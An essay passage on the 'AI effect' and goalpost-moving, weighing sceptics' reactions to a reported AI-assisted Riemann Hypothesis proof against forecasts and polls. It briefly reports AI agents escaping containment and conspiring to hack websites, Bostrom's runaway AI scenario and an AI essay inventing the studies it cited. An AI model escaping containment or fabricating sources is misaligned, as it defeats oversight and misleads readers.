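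Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion was evidence only of its skill at chess. The writer Fred Reed, whom The Daily Omnivore quotes, thought it unfair to judge the machine differently from a person, since anyone would call him very bright if he beat the champion. But a person who plays that well has learned chess with a mind that also talks, plans and learns other things, and Deep Blue had no such mind.

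Krašovec has a psychological explanation for the AI effect. People know their own intelligence only as self-awareness, so they assume that intelligence requires self-awareness. When they meet a capable machine that they are sure is not self-aware, they avoid the contradiction by denying that it is intelligent. The opposite mistake is the ELIZA effect, in which people credit a simple chatbot with understanding and feelings.

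A May 2024 survey provides some evidence for this. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 American adults whether AI could match humans at various tasks without subjective experience, meaning perceptions and feelings of its own. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Most researchers did not think it necessary for any of the tasks.

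The median member of the public also gave only a 5% chance that AI systems already had such experience. Someone who holds both views and then reads an excellent long book by an AI has to deny that the book is good, decide that AI probably has feelings, or decide that writing such a book never required feelings. The researchers' answers show that people can avoid the problem by not linking feelings to writing good books, so the habit is less universal than Krašovec suggests.

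### The charge of moving the goalposts

Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people say that of course AI can do whatever it did most recently, that nobody ever denied it, and that they will reconsider when it does something harder. He remembers that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have counted it as a warning sign if AI agents escaped containment and conspired to hack websites, or if AI solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium Prize problems. He thinks these things have now happened and that honest sceptics should react as they once said they would.

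The charge has five steps:

1. Sceptics said that a task required real intelligence, or that they would worry once AI could do it.
2. An AI system did the task.
3. The sceptics now say that the task was not a good sign after all, and name a harder one.
4. They have done this many times.
5. So no result would change their minds, and their present doubts are no guide to what AI can do.

Step 1 needs checking for each person, because "sceptics" covers many people. If one professor said in 2006 that an AI solution to a Millennium Problem would alarm her, and another says in 2026 that it doesn't alarm him, neither has changed position. Aaronson reports the old consensus from memory and doesn't name anyone who has gone back on it. He is his own best example of someone who held the earlier view, and he did change his mind.

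Step 5 doesn't follow even when the same person has changed the test, because the original test may have been a bad one. Suppose a teacher checks whether a girl can read by asking her to read a page aloud. She does it perfectly, but he then learns that her brother has read it to her so often that she knows it by heart. The teacher would be right to try another page. Her performance is hardly any evidence that she can read, since a child who couldn't read but had memorized the page would have done just as well.

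People choose a test because they expect that only something with a broader ability could pass it. If a machine passes using a method that does not carry over to other tasks, the test was a poor proxy for that ability and people should replace it. This is the best reply to the charge that they are moving the goalposts, and Yudkowsky's partial defence of the AI effect relies on the same point.

But saying that a machine's method does not carry over to other tasks is a testable claim about what the machine can't do. This was easy to confirm for Deep Blue, but it is harder to claim about Claude, which also writes software and holds conversations. Anyone who dismisses the Riemann proof as "only mathematics" is predicting that the same system will fail at other tasks, and should name those tasks.

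Some critics have never proposed a test for whether machines think. An essayist in The American Scholar starts from Ada Lovelace's remark that a computer can do whatever people know how to order it to perform, and argues that computers will keep performing amazing feats, none of which will show that they think. The essayist can't fairly be accused of moving the goalposts, having never accepted any feat as proof of thinking. But the view doesn't help predict which tasks machines will master next. It also fits older programs better than Claude, because nobody knew how to order a computer to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, even though the engineers knew how to order it to learn.

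### Saying beforehand what a pass would show

Outsiders often can't tell whether someone has dropped a test because it was a poor proxy or because they dislike the result. It helps if people say beforehand which test they mean, what a pass would change their mind about and by how much, and any ways of passing that wouldn't count. Someone who wrote in 1990 that a chess program would impress them only if it also learned other games could dismiss Deep Blue without being evasive.

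Such a statement also commits the speaker to becoming less confident if the machine fails. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will be able to run a research laboratory by 2035. She gives AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Problem before 2030, and says that a solution would raise her estimate to 50%. If 2030 arrives without one, her estimate should fall to about 17%, because her present 20% has to be the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 16.7%). Likewise, enthusiasts who would become more confident after a success should become less confident after a long wait without one.

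*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) set milestones for AI in advance and graded them during the year. One was to solve the hardest problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, chosen because the systems that won gold in 2025 had all failed on problem 6. Several systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 in July 2026, so that milestone was clearly met. Another was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top venue in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs or counterexamples, but this milestone was harder to grade because a correct proof may not make a publishable paper.

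### What people expected a Riemann proof to show

Yudkowsky believes that people had made such a statement about the Riemann Hypothesis. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, he calls it "the singular math result that had been named, in advance" as the sign of dangerously advanced AI, and says that this went on for three decades. Earlier texts support only part of this:

- Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who later ran some of the checks on Alpöge's proof, said in 2024 that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis. He added that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". Häggström gives this as an example of the warning.
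- Häggström also remembered Scott Alexander using the Riemann Hypothesis this way in 2019. When he looked it up, he found that Alexander had written about a different famous problem, P versus NP.
- In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that someone asks to prove the hypothesis and that turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. Understanding AI cites this to explain why the problem matters so much to people in AI. But Bostrom's scenario is about a harmless request with a terrible result, and he did not offer the proof as a warning sign.

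So at least one expert did name the hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. Nobody seems to have counted whether people named it more often than any other problem. Häggström's slip, which he corrected himself, shows how easily people can misremember extra examples once a problem has been solved.

The count matters because of an argument Yudkowsky makes in the same post. After earlier results, people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Solving a single problem that people had chosen beforehand would rule this out. If they had named ten, whichever was solved first would look like the one they had predicted. The Clay Institute's list is more reliable than anyone's memory of which problems were named. It contained six unsolved problems at the start of 2026, and by the end of November AI had played a large part in proofs about three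 of them, although Peter Woit disputes how much the Yang–Mills proof settles. Selection from a huge pool of problems can't easily explain that.

Yudkowsky is alarmed because he expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The uranium shows that the production line works, though it is not yet a weapon.

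Understanding AI raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence that solved the Riemann Hypothesis does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Models that solve the hardest problems could still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. In BNT's *Изкуственият интелект овладя математиката*, the number theorist Andrew Granville suggests that mathematics is easy for AI because people can show the computer a clear goal, whereas nobody can say exactly what the goal is when they ask for a beautiful poem.

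Granville's explanation is compatible with Yudkowsky's alarm, since both expect AI to do best on tasks where a computer can check for success. The main question is how much other work, especially AI research, is like that. A program's speed and a model's test score are easy to measure, but whether an experiment was worth running is much harder to measure. Häggström thinks mathematical ability has a lot in common with the ability to do AI research, and he expects self-improving AI within months. Understanding AI sees the same similarity but says nobody knows whether that will happen. The proof is therefore strong evidence about tasks with checkable answers and weak evidence about other tasks. In physics, chemistry and biology, checking an answer often takes a real experiment, which, as Inc. Russia points out, AI can't shorten.

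Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Institute, has also called mathematics the canary in the coal mine. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, which relays his BBC interview, shows that he was mainly predicting large changes in science and society. He worried about safety too, but did not say that disaster was close. A reader who saw only the metaphor could easily think he and Yudkowsky had made the same claim.

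People also play down the proof by saying that a problem solved sooner than expected must have been easier than expected. Häggström calls this "mostly cope", but the argument is partly right, because an early solution is evidence both that the problem was easier and that AI is better than people thought. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, accepted the point and replied that much more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected.

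A rival proof could show how hard the problem was. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a draft of more than 900 pages with other mathematicians. Mowshowitz notes that Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can repair it, one person working without AI was close to a proof in 2026, and Claude's part would be weaker evidence of superhuman ability, though six weeks would still be remarkably fast.

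Alpöge's contribution also limits what the proof shows about AI alone. He writes that he had the idea to combine two lines of thought and guided the work to the right setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The mathematician Steven Strogatz described the pair as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

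The same article quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who objects that the real question in mathematics is "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it. Mathematicians had said as much before November, so this isn't a new standard. The Fields medallists wrote in September that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. In March, Terence Tao had told a podcaster that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure" a proof needs new mathematics or a new connection between distant subjects. Because he said in March what a proof would show, people can hold him to it. Understanding AI reports that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to judge whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

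### Why a forecast moved later while AI improved

Forecasts record how far people change their minds, though they need careful reading. In January 2020 a Metaculus user, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when somebody would announce such a system. Well over 1,600 people have answered, and their median has moved in both directions:

| Date of reading | Median forecast | Time left until then |
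|---|---|---|
| August 31, 2025 | April 19, 2027 | 20 months |
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | 24 months |
| Spring 2026 | April 11, 2028 | About 2 years |
| July 26, 2026 | August 23, 2028 | 25 months |
| October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | 10 months |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast date on Metaculus moved 16 months later, although benchmark scores kept rising. The passing of time can explain the shift, even if forecasters had not become less impressed by AI. In August 2025, they gave a 25% chance that such a system would arrive before January 9, 2026, a 50% chance before April 2027 and a 75% chance before June 2030. January 2026 then passed without one. If they kept the rest of the forecast in proportion, the new median was the date that originally had 62.5% of the probability before it (the lost 25% plus half of the remaining 75%). That date is between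 April 2027 and June 2030, as are the later median dates, April 2028 and August 2028.

Strict criteria could also explain why the date kept receding. An earlier version of the page, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to do all of the following:

- pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation;
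- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas;
- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its own exam answers. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and a company gains little by teaching its model an Atari game. On the play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. Using criteria from 2020 prevents people from changing the standard later. But a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would satisfy none of these criteria, and they may now measure whether anyone bothers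 to run an old set of tests.

By late October, the Metaculus forecast had returned to the earlier date of September 2027. The passing of time only pushes the date later, so forecasters must have become more optimistic about fast progress. The Navier–Stokes proof and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts both appeared in those three months, but so did new models and much else. The Riemann proof came too late to have any effect.

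After the Riemann proof, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. He did so after a series of results in late November, some of which nobody had independently checked. This implies that he considered the results about 1.9 times as likely if AGI would arrive by 2028 as if it would not.

Traders reacted far more strongly on P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who saw the price of a resolution before 2028 rise from 5% to over 50% on a real-money market in about a week. That implies a likelihood ratio of at least 19. A proof of one theorem should be stronger evidence about another theorem than about all intellectual work. But Mowshowitz thought the jump was an overreaction, although he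 also thought 5% had been too low. He thought the same market's odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low to make sense, so its prices are a rough guide at best.

### What the public believes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that AI experts, superforecasters and members of the American public gave between April 20 and May 11, 2026, before any of the autumn's proofs. The public group numbered about 1,400 when the project began. Many of them had been especially keen participants in earlier research, and weighting their answers to match the population can't correct for that. Two of the questions used METR's measure of the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that an AI model can complete 80% of the time.

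| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which AI manages tasks of 8 hours or more (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI's importance by 2040, on a scale up to 10 (mean) | 8.1 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Expect a good overall effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

On the importance scale, 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The importance ratings come from people who also took part in 2025. Since then, the average rating had risen by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts, but by only 0.07 among the public.

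The public nearly agreed with the experts about 2026 but expected much slower progress after that. From a starting point of 1.5 hours, the public expected the figure to double to three hours in about eight months, then take a decade to reach eight hours. These forecasts are medians of separate questions, so few individuals may have held exactly this pair of views. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, already above the public's forecast for the end of the year.

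The experts' forecast for AGI is later than those of Metaculus or Legg. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Part of the gap comes from the question's wording, which requires the system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when more than half of its own panel would agree that AGI exists, so the forecast depends on reception as well as capability. A panellist who expects the AI effect to persist should therefore give a later date. This type of question is easy to misreport. A reader's comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks it for revising an earlier report after such an error.

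An older comparison suggests that belief that AGI is possible grew after ChatGPT came out. Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University asked nearly 500 American adults in March 2021, and a similar number in April 2023, whether people could build a computer system able to perform any intellectual task a human can. TBR News Media's *What does the American public really think of AI?* reports that the 2023 group believed more strongly that this was possible. But the researchers had to switch survey platforms between the two dates, so some of the change may come from differences in who answered.

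Polls from autumn 2026 mostly measured worry about AI. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, just after the Navier–Stokes announcement. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate one. Shorouk News' *استطلاع* reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. People who fear extinction presumably expect AI to become very powerful. But someone who is worried about jobs or the environment could say AI is developing too fast and still think chatbots aren't very intelligent.

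News reports of these two polls mention no question about the mathematical results, so we can't tell from them how many people had heard of the results. Without that number, a later poll on whether people believe such results would be hard to interpret. Suppose 30% of people agree that AI helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. If 35% had heard the news, six in seven of those who heard it believed it, but if 90% had heard, only one in three did. A pollster can tell these cases apart by first asking people whether they have heard of the proof, then asking those who have whether they believe it.

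Prior opinions of AI may affect people's judgments even when they have the evidence in front of them. For *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), Cun, Ren and colleagues asked 129 people to rate the reasoning in two texts on the same topic, one by an AI and one by a person. About nine in ten correctly guessed which was the AI's. Those who rated the AI's text lower tended to say that AI is weak at logic, and Cun and colleagues conclude that such preconceptions lower the ratings. But participants gave their general opinions in the same session, so reading a weak text may instead have lowered their opinion of AI. Some of those who preferred the AI's text praised its evidence, although the AI had invented the studies it cited.

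A pollster should also ask people who believe the proof what they think it means for other kinds of work. People who haven't heard of it need only a news report, and those who doubt it need to know how outsiders checked it. Neither would help an accountant who accepts the proof but thinks it has no bearing on her job. She would need to see how well the same model handles a set of accounts.
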